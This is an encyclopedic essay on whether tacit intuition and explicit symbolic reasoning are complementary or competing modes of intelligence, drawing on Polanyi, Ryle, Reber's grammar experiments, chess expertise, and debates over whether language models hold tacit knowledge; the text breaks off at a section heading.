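# Tacit intuition and explicit symbolic reasoning as complementary or competing modes of intelligence

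## What the question asks

Tacit intuition and explicit symbolic reasoning are two ways in which people, and perhaps machines, get from a question to an answer. Someone who meets a friend on a crowded station platform recognises the face at once but cannot say how. Most people, asked to describe the friend to a stranger, would mention hair, glasses and a rough age, which would also fit many others on the platform. To multiply 17 by 24, the same person takes a pencil and adds 17 × 20 = 340 to 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408, and anyone can check each step. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these are really two kinds of intelligence, whether they help or hinder each other, and whether a mind or a machine would do best with only one.

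Recognising the friend draws on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that someone can use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its name. The judgement "that's Maria" is an intuition, meaning that it comes to mind without a sequence of steps the person is aware of. The person has the tacit knowledge all the time, whereas the intuition happens to them at a particular moment. Dörfler and Ackermann (2012), who study how managers and scientists use intuition, add in *Understanding intuition* that an intuition comes fast and without effort, takes in the whole situation at once, and brings a feeling of confidence without apparent evidence.

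The multiplication is explicit reasoning, which reaches a conclusion through intermediate steps that the reasoner states or could state. It also uses a symbolic representation, in which reusable parts are arranged to determine the meaning of the whole. The digits 2 and 4 can form 24 or 42, depending on their order, and ten digits are enough to write any whole number. Explicit reasoning usually uses symbols, but each can occur without the other. A pocket calculator manipulates symbols without stating any reasons, and a carpenter can explain a joint step by step by pointing at the wood.

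The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used almost the same pair of cases, an angry woman's face and 17 × 24, to introduce the best-known version of dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into an intuitive kind and a deliberate kind. In *Of 2 Minds*, Kahneman calls the fast, automatic kind System 1 and the slow, effortful kind System 2. Even the multiplication involves some intuition. He points out that before doing any work, a reader knows that it is a multiplication problem and that neither 12,609 nor 123 can be the answer, but cannot be sure that the answer isn't 568.

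A mode is a way of getting from input to answer, defined by its steps and representations and not by whether the answer is right. A child who works out 17 × 24 in steps, writes 17 × 4 = 58, and ends up with 398 has reasoned explicitly and got the wrong answer. Someone who waves at a stranger they took for a friend has had a mistaken intuition. If correctness were part of the definition, that would already settle which mode is better. Modes are also not separate agents in the head. Kahneman writes about his two systems as characters, but he openly says that this describes thinking without explaining it.

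### Five contrasts that usually get run together

Writers who separate intuition from reasoning tend to have several differences in mind. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, Evans (2008) listed 22 pairs of attributes from the theories he reviewed, ranging from "rapid" against "slow" to "shared with animals" against "uniquely human", and concluded that they do not all map sensibly onto two systems. Arguments about intuition and reasoning rely mostly on five contrasts. The table applies these to the face, the multiplication and a third example, understanding a simple sentence in one's own language.

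| Contrast | What differs | A friend's face | 17 × 24 on paper | A simple sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast / slow | how long the answer takes | fast | slow | fast |
| unconscious / conscious | whether the person is aware of the steps | unconscious | conscious | unconscious |
| unsayable / sayable | whether the person can put the knowledge into words | mostly unsayable | sayable | mostly unsayable |
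| associative / rule-based | the kind of operation | probably associative | rule-based | rule-based, on the usual account |
| distributed / compositional | the form of the representation | probably distributed | compositional | compositional, on the usual account |

The last two rows need explaining. Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, calls a process associative when it relies on similarity and on what has tended to occur close together in time. A rule-based process works on symbolic structures that contain variables. The pencil-and-paper method relies on a rule of this kind, n × (a + b) = n × a + n × b, which holds even for numbers nobody has multiplied before. A distributed representation spreads its content over many units, none of which stands for one part of the thing represented. A compositional representation has separable parts that can recur elsewhere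 in a different arrangement.

The five are worth separating because they don't always line up, and understanding a sentence is the clearest case. Any English speaker who reads "The mother of Anna blamed herself" knows at once that the mother took the blame, although "Anna" is closer to "herself". The way the phrases nest determines who "herself" refers to, whatever names are used. Few speakers could state this rule, yet they can't choose not to follow it. Kahneman lists understanding simple sentences among the things people cannot stop themselves from doing.

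In *Language at a glance*, Fallon and Pylkkänen (2024) flashed short sentences on a screen, all words at once, while recording the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Within 130 milliseconds, an area on the left side of the brain responded to strings with a subject, verb and object. That is less time than it takes to say one syllable (Pylkkänen, 2026). The response came whether or not the sentence was grammatical or made sense, so the brain seems to be detecting only basic phrase structure. This alone doesn't prove that the brain applies rules that early, since a well-trained pattern detector might respond to noun-verb-noun in the same way. The evidence for rules comes from cases like Anna's mother. The recordings show that sensitivity to structure doesn't have to wait for slow, conscious thought.

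Other paired features can also occur separately. The capital of France comes to mind quickly and without deliberate effort, yet it is easy to put into words. Trying to place an odd noise in the night is slow, conscious work, yet most of it consists of waiting for a similar sound to come to mind. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, objected that the older distinctions Sloman's paper had gathered under one heading "are not all the same". One of their examples is the question of whether Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The rule-based answer is bank teller, because two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Reaching that answer takes one application of one rule, so rule-based thinking need not go step by step.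 Another example is the Bayesian network, a program that weighs many pieces of soft, partial evidence against each other, which sounds associative, while strictly following the laws of probability, which is rule-based.

Some psychologists even doubt that the associative/rule-based contrast distinguishes intuition from deliberation. Evans and Stanovich (2013) quote Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who hold that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules. If they are right, the fourth row of the table cannot distinguish the face example from the multiplication example, though the first three rows still could.

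### The same pairing in machines

In *The Process of Education* (1960), a book about schooling, the psychologist Jerome Bruner distinguished intuitive from analytic thinking. *Two Modes of Thought* (Dewey, 2007) quotes the core of his chapter on the subject, "Intuitive and analytic thinking". Analytic thinking goes a step at a time, and the thinker can usually report the steps accurately. Intuitive thinking seems to rest on an "implicit perception of the total problem", and the thinker reaches an answer, "which may be right or wrong", with little idea how.

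Three years later another psychologist, Ulric Neisser, noted that many writers had drawn such a line, and that programmers trying to build intelligent machines faced a similar choice between "sequential" programs, which do one thing after another, and "parallel" ones, which do many things at once. He thought this could not be a coincidence. At the time, the intuitive side was the difficult one for machines. *Pattern Recognition by Machine*, which Selfridge (1960) wrote with Neisser, opened with the view that computers could surely think but could not yet perceive.

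Neisser's pairing was a good guess, but the contrast between sequential and parallel processing is a sixth contrast, and it doesn't determine the other five. Gigerenzer and Regier mention Geoffrey Hinton's distinction between inferences that a network makes by settling once and those that require it to settle several times in a row. The same network, with the same distributed representations, can make both kinds.

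Present-day AI routinely mixes the two modes. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, joined by numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts, example by example, until the outputs are right. Nobody writes its rules, and what it has learned is stored in millions or billions of numbers that no one can read off as sentences, so people often compare it with tacit knowledge. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and so can also write text. Given 17 × 24, it might write 408 immediately, or it might first write out 340 and 68 and then add them. The intermediate text it writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The neural network produces every word of these explicit steps.

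### What "competing" and "complementary" can mean

The two modes can compete by interference, where using one makes the other perform worse. The stock example is a pianist who is playing a passage well, starts thinking about which finger comes next, and stumbles. Kahneman's warning not to work out 17 × 24 while turning left into dense traffic is about a different problem, in which two effortful tasks draw on the same limited attention and neither has to be intuitive.

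Conflict over a response is different because both modes can work well and still give different answers. Kahneman asks readers to say whether each word in a column is in upper or lower case. When the words are "upper" and "lower", people slow down and stammer, though nearly all of them get it right. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with fins pointing in different directions look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Theorists disagree about how such conflicts arise. In what Evans calls parallel-competitive theories, such as Sloman's, both processes run at the same time and compete. In default-interventionist theories, intuition answers first, and deliberation then lets that answer stand or overrides it.

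A felt conflict is weaker evidence for two modes of intelligence than it looks, because two pieces of explicit reasoning can also conflict. Gigerenzer and Regier use the puzzle in which a game-show host opens a losing door and offers the contestant a switch to the other closed door. People feel torn, but there are explicit arguments for both switching and staying, each valid under its own assumptions about how the host behaves.

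Theories and designs can also be rivals. Sloman opens with what he calls one of the oldest conundrums in psychology, whether people are fundamentally parallel processors working along associative links or analysts who manipulate symbols in sequence. Engineers face a practical version when they decide whether to spend a budget on writing rules or on training a network. This rivalry can be fierce even if the two modes work well together in every person, so showing that chess masters both recognise patterns and calculate does not refute an engineer who thinks one design would be enough.

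"Complementary" is just as slippery. In its most demanding sense it means that two modes together do better than the better of them alone. Suppose intuition on its own solves 70 problems out of 100 and calculation on its own solves 60. A combination that solves 65 improves on calculation and still falls short of complementarity, because intuition alone would have done better. How much there is to gain depends on whether the two fail on different problems. If calculation solves 20 of the 30 that intuition misses, then someone who always knew which mode to trust would solve 90. If everything that calculation solves, intuition solves too, even perfect choosing gets no further than 70. (Choosing isn't the only way to combine them. A rough sense of size that catches a slipped digit halfway through a sum can rescue a problem that neither mode would have solved alone.)

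Separately, one mode may be unable to work without the other. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 has to recognise the digits and remember that 4 × 7 is 28, and does neither by working through steps. Kahneman describes the slow system as working mostly on impressions that the fast one supplies, which it usually accepts with little change. The dependence may run only one way, since nobody needs arithmetic to recognise a friend. This dependence also makes the 60 in the example above hard to measure, because nobody has ever tested a person who could calculate but not recognise anything.

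Each mode may also help develop the other, over months rather than within one problem. Kahneman gives the examples of reading and chess, skills that become fast and automatic with prolonged practice. Evans cites Keith Stanovich's similar suggestion that goals people first adopt by reflection can become automatic with repetition. Tacit skill can also become explicit, when someone notices what they have been doing well and turns it into a maxim. But not all tacit knowledge begins as explicit instruction. Evans also points to experiments in which people learn to control a complicated system without ever knowing a rule they could state.

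These senses are compatible. Sloman says in the same abstract that his two systems serve complementary functions and can produce different answers to one problem at the same time.

### What it would take for one mode to be best

The single-best-mode claim holds that one mode is at least as good as any other mode, or any mixture of modes, on every task that matters. People who defend or attack this claim often have stronger or weaker versions of it in mind. Let $V(m, t, c)$ be how well mode $m$ does on task $t$ with a budget $c$ of time, energy or money.

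- Best in principle: there is a mode $m$ such that, once $c$ is large enough, $V(m, t, c) \ge V(m', t, c)$ for every task $t$ and every rival $m'$, mixtures included.
- Best at a given cost: the same inequality holds for every task at some fixed, affordable $c$.
- Best for one kind of task: the inequality holds at that $c$ for the tasks in some class, such as arithmetic, and may fail elsewhere.

Chess shows the difference between claiming that explicit reasoning is best in principle and claiming that it is best for a person with limited time. The game has finitely many positions, so a player with unlimited time could in principle work out every line to the end and never make a mistake. This supports the first claim, but it doesn't help someone with two hours on the clock. Kahneman's remark that deliberate thought is much too slow to take over routine decisions counts only against the second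 claim. The weakest claim, that one mode is best for certain tasks, is compatible with the two being complementary. If calculation is best for multiplication and intuition for recognizing faces, that is a reason to want both.

Reasoning models show why the words "mixtures included" matter. If one such model beat every other system at everything, a supporter of intuition could credit the neural network that chose each word, while a supporter of explicit reasoning could credit the written steps. Running the same model on the same problems with and without its chain of thought would at least show how much the steps contribute.

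## Tacit knowledge, or what people can do but cannot say

What a person or a network contributes without writing anything down is harder to describe than a chain of thought, which anyone can read. Most attempts begin with Polanyi's claim that we can know more than we can tell. His main example, in Polanyi (1962), *Tacit Knowing*, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how they stay upright, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride. They must in some sense know how to make each of the small muscular movements involved, since they keep getting them right, but they couldn't tell anyone what the movements are.

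Faces are his other example. The British police of his day had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on, from which a witness could assemble a suspect's likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others. When interrogators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, Harry Gold, Fuchs hesitated, and he recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

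### Attending to and relying on

Polanyi explained such cases by distinguishing focal awareness, which is awareness of whatever a person is attending to, from subsidiary awareness, which is awareness of the things they rely on to attend to it. Someone who gropes along a dark corridor with a stick for the first time feels it jerk against their palm. With practice they stop noticing the jerks and feel the tip of the stick hitting the wall. They still rely on the jerks, but they are now attending to the wall. Words work similarly. If someone says "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound, the meaning fades.

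On this account the cyclist can't tell because people can describe what they attend to, and are often unsure about what they merely rely on. Tacit knowledge therefore doesn't have to be unconscious. A skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of their whole body and still can't say by what principle they keep their balance. At the other extreme, Polanyi cites an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. (The stumbling pianist is one of Polanyi's examples too, and psychologists have since tested whether that kind of attention does harm.)

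One objection is that people teach skills all the time, so somebody must be able to put them into words. Polanyi replied that instructions work only if the pupil makes an effort to carry them out, and in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher did not say. Medical students, for example, struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. This shows that instruction alone is never enough, but not that some particular part of the skill can never be taught in words, since a better teacher may be able to say what the last one left out.

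### Three kinds, tried on a bicycle

"Cannot tell" might mean that the cyclist can't say it yet, that they never could, or that nobody could. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by why it stays unsaid. He distinguishes relational, somatic and collective kinds, and finds more than one of them in riding a bicycle.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that the other person needs it. Collins (2001) gives the example of two scientists who focus on different variables in the same experiment, so that one doesn't mention what the other doesn't think to ask. In the 1970s he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that nobody managed it from written sources alone. Similarly, a friend may never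 tell an adult learning to ride a bicycle to steer towards the side they are falling to, though it takes only one sentence to say.

Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do. Knowing that you steer into the fall isn't enough, because the right amount of steering depends on speed and lean. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the rule: the radius of the turn should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. The physics behind it is

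$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan \alpha},$$

where $r$ is the radius, $v$ the speed, $\alpha$ the lean and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist who leans 6 degrees at 18 km/h needs a turn with a radius of about 24 metres. At half the speed they need about 6 metres. Nobody does this sum while wobbling, and Polanyi says the formula is useless unless the rider knows it tacitly.

Collins thinks the only obstacle here is human slowness. A robot with faster reactions might ride by the formula. He also mentions cycling on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong and a rider would take about two and a half times as long to topple. That is hardly enough time for mental arithmetic, but it makes the limit seem a matter of degree. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) claims the opposite, that such knowledge is impossible to write down because the variables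 all affect each other continuously. This is a good argument against a list of if-then rules but a less convincing one against writing anything at all, since physicists write differential equations to describe continuously interacting quantities.

Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, also objects that a human cyclist's knowledge doesn't become any less tacit because a robot can ride by a formula. He thinks Collins has confused the task with the knowledge of how to do it. If tacit knowledge is what someone can use but can't fully put into words, Thornton is right about the cyclist. The robot is still relevant to whether the task can only be done tacitly. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins concedes that he hasn't quite reconciled treating knowledge as a kind of stuff with his view that only humans know anything.

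Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living in one. A cyclist in traffic needs it to judge whether a driver's glance means "go ahead" or "I haven't seen you", and the conventions differ between cities and change over time. Collins holds that, as far as we can foresee, nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit, though he adds that some genius may manage it tomorrow. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that a group holds the knowledge. It's hard to see what would distinguish the two accounts in traffic, because each cyclist might have their own habits, which other road users keep correcting until they roughly match.

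### Ryle's regress and Carroll's tortoise

Polanyi also made a much stronger claim, that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Someone who has learned a driving manual by heart without ever having seen a car must still find out which lever the text refers to. The best-known argument for something like this comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in a lecture called "Knowing How and Knowing That" and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle's target was the view that to act intelligently is first to think about how to act and then to do what the thinking recommends. His argument runs:

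1. Suppose that someone acts intelligently only if they first consult a rule about how to act.
2. Consulting a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly. They can pick an irrelevant rule, or misjudge what it requires here.
3. So to consult the rule intelligently, they must first consult another rule, about how to consult rules.
4. The same goes for that other rule, and so on without end.
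5. Nobody can finish an endless series of consultations before acting, yet people do act intelligently. So the supposition is false.

A cyclist who has learned to brake gently on wet roads still has to notice that this road counts as wet, and that the rule matters more just now than the one about keeping up with traffic. A further rule about what counts as wet would also need applying. A defender of the view Ryle attacks can reply that the right rule simply comes to mind, neither intelligently nor stupidly, so no further rule is needed. This may save the view from Ryle's objection, but the cyclist is still doing something without consulting a rule.

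Lewis Carroll had told a similar story about logic in 1895, in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", and Ryle drew on it. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to grant that if these two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise has Achilles write this down as a third premise, then asks why he must accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then so is the conclusion, and then a fifth. Adding premises never helps, because the Tortoise accepts each one but does not infer the conclusion from them.

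Unlike Ryle's cyclist, who is exercising a physical skill, the Tortoise is doing purely explicit reasoning, so the example shows that even a proof needs somebody who can take the step from the premises to the conclusion. Similarly, a computer file containing the line "if A and B, then Z" does nothing until a program reads it and acts on it, and adding more lines to the file doesn't change that.

However, applying a rule can take little intelligence. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic because of how its circuits work, without consulting any rules. These arguments therefore show only that using explicit rules always requires some ability to apply them that is not one more rule to consult. In people this is often a real skill, like seeing that the road is wet. The regress doesn't show that the skill is mysterious, that nobody else could describe it, or that tacit knowledge is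 better. Written multiplication depends on recognising digits, but that is no reason to trust a hunch about the product over the calculation on paper.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most academic philosophers since Ryle have held that knowing how to do something is to a considerable extent independent of knowing facts about it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed in "Knowing How" (2001), and began with the regress argument. They took it to assume that people use knowledge of how to do something whenever they do it, and that they contemplate a fact before using their knowledge of it. But people digest food without knowing how to, so the first assumption holds only for intentional actions. And someone who opens a door uses their knowledge that turning the knob will open it, usually without stating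 it to themselves. If that counts as contemplating the fact, then contemplating isn't an intentional action, so it needs no know-how of its own and the regress doesn't start.

Stanley and Williamson argue from grammar that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. "She knows how to ride" looks like "she knows where to park" and "she knows when to leave", which are about facts. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. This isn't quite enough, because Hannah could watch a neighbour cycle past, know that the neighbour's way of riding is a way for her to ride, and still fall off. They therefore add that she must think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about it that is tied to doing it.

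Critics replied that "practical mode of presentation" is just another name for know-how. Stanley and Williamson answered that philosophers have to posit special ways of thinking in other cases too, for instance to explain how thinking "I am on fire" differs from thinking that some person, who happens to be me, is on fire. That makes the idea more credible, but it doesn't explain what makes this way of thinking practical.

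Much of the remaining dispute is about ability. Stanley and Williamson argue that a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play, so knowing how to do something can't be the same as being able to do it. *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (Glick 2012) defends the older view with qualifications, starting from what people gain when they learn to do something. It distinguishes two sorts of ability to deal with the counterexamples. Others think the reply misses Ryle's point altogether. Small's *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* argues that Ryle wanted to explain intelligent action more than to classify knowledge, and quotes his remark that applying a rule "is not a process of considering propositions".

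This dispute matters less than one might expect for the question of what people can say. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Hannah knows a fact of the form "this is a way for me to ride", but she can't put into words what "this" refers to, so her knowledge is still tacit.

### Learning a grammar nobody explained

Polanyi welcomed experiments designed to measure how much people can say about what they have learned, which none of these arguments does. Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but they failed to identify those syllables when questioned. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 but accepted it in 1960.

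Arthur Reber's experiments, which he began publishing in 1967, shaped the later debate. (Reber in psychology and Collins in sociology both spent decades on tacit knowledge, but they admit in *Ships that pass in the night* (Collins and Reber, 2013) that neither had read or cited the other.) Reber made up a grammar for strings of letters, in the form of a diagram of points joined by arrows. Each arrow was labelled with a letter, and any route from the entrance to the exit spelled a grammatical string. In a toy version, T or V leads from the entrance to a middle point, P loops there any number of times, and X leads to the exit. TX and VPPX are then grammatical, but TXP is not. Reber's real grammar had more points and loops.

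Participants memorised a set of grammatical strings in what they took to be a memory experiment. Reber then told them that the strings followed rules, without saying which, and asked them to sort new strings into those that obeyed the rules and those that broke them. They got about 79% right, where guessing would give 50%, and could not state the rules. Later versions of the experiment have mostly found lower scores, often between 60% and 70%. In a 1969 follow-up, Reber changed the letters halfway through and kept the diagram, and what people had learned carried over. When he changed the diagram, it didn't. He concluded that people had learned the abstract structure, and had done so unconsciously. (He also found that telling people to look for rules could make them do worse.)

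Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) doubted that this knowledge was unconscious. They had participants mark the letters in each test string that made it grammatical or ungrammatical, then calculated how often someone relying only on the marked features would have been right. The result matched the participants' actual accuracy, which left nothing for unconscious knowledge to explain. On their account, people had conscious rules, but these were many, small and partly wrong, such as which pair of letters can come first. Reber and his colleagues answered that people will mark letters when told to, perhaps after judging the string on some other basis. The calculation can't rule this out, because it shows that the marks and judgements match but not which came first.

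Shanks and St John (1994) reviewed this and many similar experiments, and set two conditions for calling learning unconscious. The test of awareness must cover the information people actually used, and it must be sensitive enough to detect everything they are conscious of. Asking for the rules of Reber's grammar seems to fail both conditions, because people may have used familiar letter pairs instead of the diagram, and they can often recognise things they don't recall when asked. Shanks and St John concluded that nobody had convincingly shown unconscious learning. But the sensitivity condition is very hard to meet, because a test that detects all conscious knowledge may also detect unconscious knowledge. Zoltan Dienes and colleagues later asked participants how confident they were, and found that participants scored above chance even on strings where they believed they were guessing.

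Tacit knowledge as Polanyi described it doesn't depend on whether Reber or Dulany is right, as his example of the skier shows. It requires a gap between what people can do and what they can say. The experiments show such a gap, although its size depends on the question. Reber's participants could say little when asked for the rules, while Dulany's could say a good deal when asked about one string at a time.

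### Whether neural networks have tacit knowledge

People often compare what a trained network has learned to tacit knowledge, but the philosopher Martin Davies argued in 1990 that networks with distributed representations have none. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) sets out Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge and argues that language models meet a slightly relaxed version of them.

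Davies was looking for something between two extremes. A program with "Paris is the capital of France" in its database has explicit knowledge. A network that merely gives the right answers conforms to a rule, but to many other rules too. If it sorts cats from dogs, it might be going by the ears or by the pupils. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense requires three things:

- The inputs and outputs must mean something.
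- One internal mechanism must be responsible for all the cases that share a meaning, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in…" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to…" both lead to "Paris" by the same route, and not as two separately memorised answers.
- The inputs that share a meaning must have some common property that sends them down that route.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last of these conditions. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from the one in "drinking coffee", so the two share no property that could send them to the same mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be close. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. But closeness comes in degrees, and whether two patterns are close enough depends on whether the model uses one mechanism for both.

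Her evidence for this comes from editing experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). They found a part of a language model that seemed to store the Eiffel Tower's location, and changed its weights so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer to paraphrases of the question, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have changed only the sentence they edited. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, for good reasons. The edits didn't always spread to paraphrases and sometimes affected unrelated facts, and Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not be finding where the model stores the fact.

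Davies's sense of "tacit" also differs from Polanyi's. A model that tacitly knows, in Davies's sense, where the Eiffel Tower is will say "Paris" when asked. It can't reliably report how it reached that answer, but unlike Polanyi's cyclist, it may offer an explanation anyway. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts the craftsman, who knows that she can't explain her skill and keeps quiet, with the language model, which produces a fluent explanation whether or not it matches the model's processing.

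In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have knowledge, because they are models rather than agents. On this view, a language model knows no more than a weather simulation that predicts rain. Collins has long held that animals and machines can do things but know nothing, because they don't share our social and intentional life. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge in her sense is knowledge in any stronger sense, so she could accept much of this and still be right about the mechanism.

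More recently, Collins and Thorne (2026) have argued in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that experts' judgements about which papers to take seriously rest on talk within closed groups, which language models don't hear. In an earlier study, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. They declined to study it further because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal and the paper kept citing the same few people, and it read like a typical cranky attack on relativity. A program could look up much of this, such as the author's record and the pattern of citations, but physicists learn from each other how obscure an author or how repetitive the citations must be before they can dismiss a paper.

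Collins and Thorne also discuss an easy variant of the game-show puzzle about switching doors, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and language models were solving a year or so later. They attribute the improvement to people writing about the variant or correcting the models by hand, not to better reasoning. They then invented a new variant, on which a panel of models gave very different answers from a panel of people, and predicted that models would soon give the same answers as people. But models would also do so if their reasoning improved. Only a puzzle that nobody has written about can separate the two explanations, so the new variant could no longer do this once Collins and Thorne had published it.

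## Intuition as recognition, and when it can be trusted

Herbert Simon, who helped to found artificial intelligence, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back information from memory, and the information contains the answer. On this account, an experienced nurse senses that a baby is seriously ill in the same way that she notices a friend looks tired. Simon's view is simpler than that of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that experts respond to a whole situation without picking out its features. It also suggests that we can judge an intuition by asking what the person has stored in memory and how it got there.

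### Chess from memory

The evidence began with chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players thought. Masters considered a few good moves, while weaker players spent their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Contrary to what he expected, masters didn't consider more moves or look further ahead. De Groot said that after five seconds the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

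De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. Masters typically placed 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces correctly. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner, using middle-game positions with about 25 pieces. After one five-second look, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. They then scattered the same pieces over the board at random, and the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master didn't have a better memory in general.

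Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees groups of pieces, which they called chunks, as single items. People can briefly hold only about five items in mind, so someone who remembers 20 pieces must be packing four or five into each item. To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon timed players placing pieces. Players copying a board that stayed in view seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces unless they looked back at the original, so Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory test as the start of a new chunk. They later estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

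The master complained that he couldn't get the sense of positions taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and on calmer positions his score rose from 62% to 81%. He recognised four of the nine calmer positions as coming from games he knew, but he remembered them hardly better than the others (83% against 79%). His memory seems to have relied more on familiar parts than on familiar games.

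The result for random boards, which textbooks repeated for decades, was slightly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only three participants. The advantage is small, roughly one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale that ranks chess players, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. The chunk theory predicts a small advantage, because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will sometimes find one on a random board by chance.

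Remembering a position isn't the same as choosing a move, so these experiments support Simon's account only indirectly. Recognition could explain why good moves occur to masters early. It doesn't show that they play the moves without checking them, and de Groot's masters did check. (Programs that play chess and Go also combine a learned judgement of positions with search.)

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

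Simon's definition fits the intuitions of skilled people, but many intuitions are wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when an intuition can be trusted. They had expected to disagree. Klein, a psychologist, had studied commanders at fires, expecting them to compare two plans. Instead they usually thought of one, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. If it didn't, they adjusted it, and they turned to another plan only if that failed. Kahneman was shaped by his experience of interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He felt sure he could tell how each would turn out, and he stayed sure even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

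They agreed that people can develop skilled intuitions only if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning that there are stable relationships between things people could identify and what happens next.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Experts can use cues they can't name. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular babies and compiled a list of the signs they used. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The list became a training programme for new nurses. The nurses could put much of their tacit knowledge into words when asked about one baby at a time. Similarly,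 Dulany's participants could say more about one string of letters than about a whole grammar.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker counts as regular because good players win more often over time, even though any hand can go wrong. The price of a single share doesn't count, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted it. Long-range political forecasting doesn't count either. Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting forecasts from experts, who did no better than people who read the newspapers. An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau fits this pattern. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff.

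Confidence isn't one of the conditions for trusting an intuition, because wrong intuitions also come from memory and feel the same. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is a weak predictor of later grades, so a good guess would be much closer to the average student's. People have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, without realizing it.

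The weakness of the two conditions is that someone can explain away almost any expert's failure afterwards by saying that the environment was irregular or the practice inadequate. Baseball scouts had years of watching players to learn from, but they neglected important statistics and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Kahneman and Klein use the scouts to show that people can have compelling intuitions without skill, and the case also suggests that long experience in a fairly regular environment isn't always enough. One independent check is whether a formula predicts the outcome from information the expert also had. If it does, an irregular environment doesn't explain the expert's failure.

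### Kind and wicked environments

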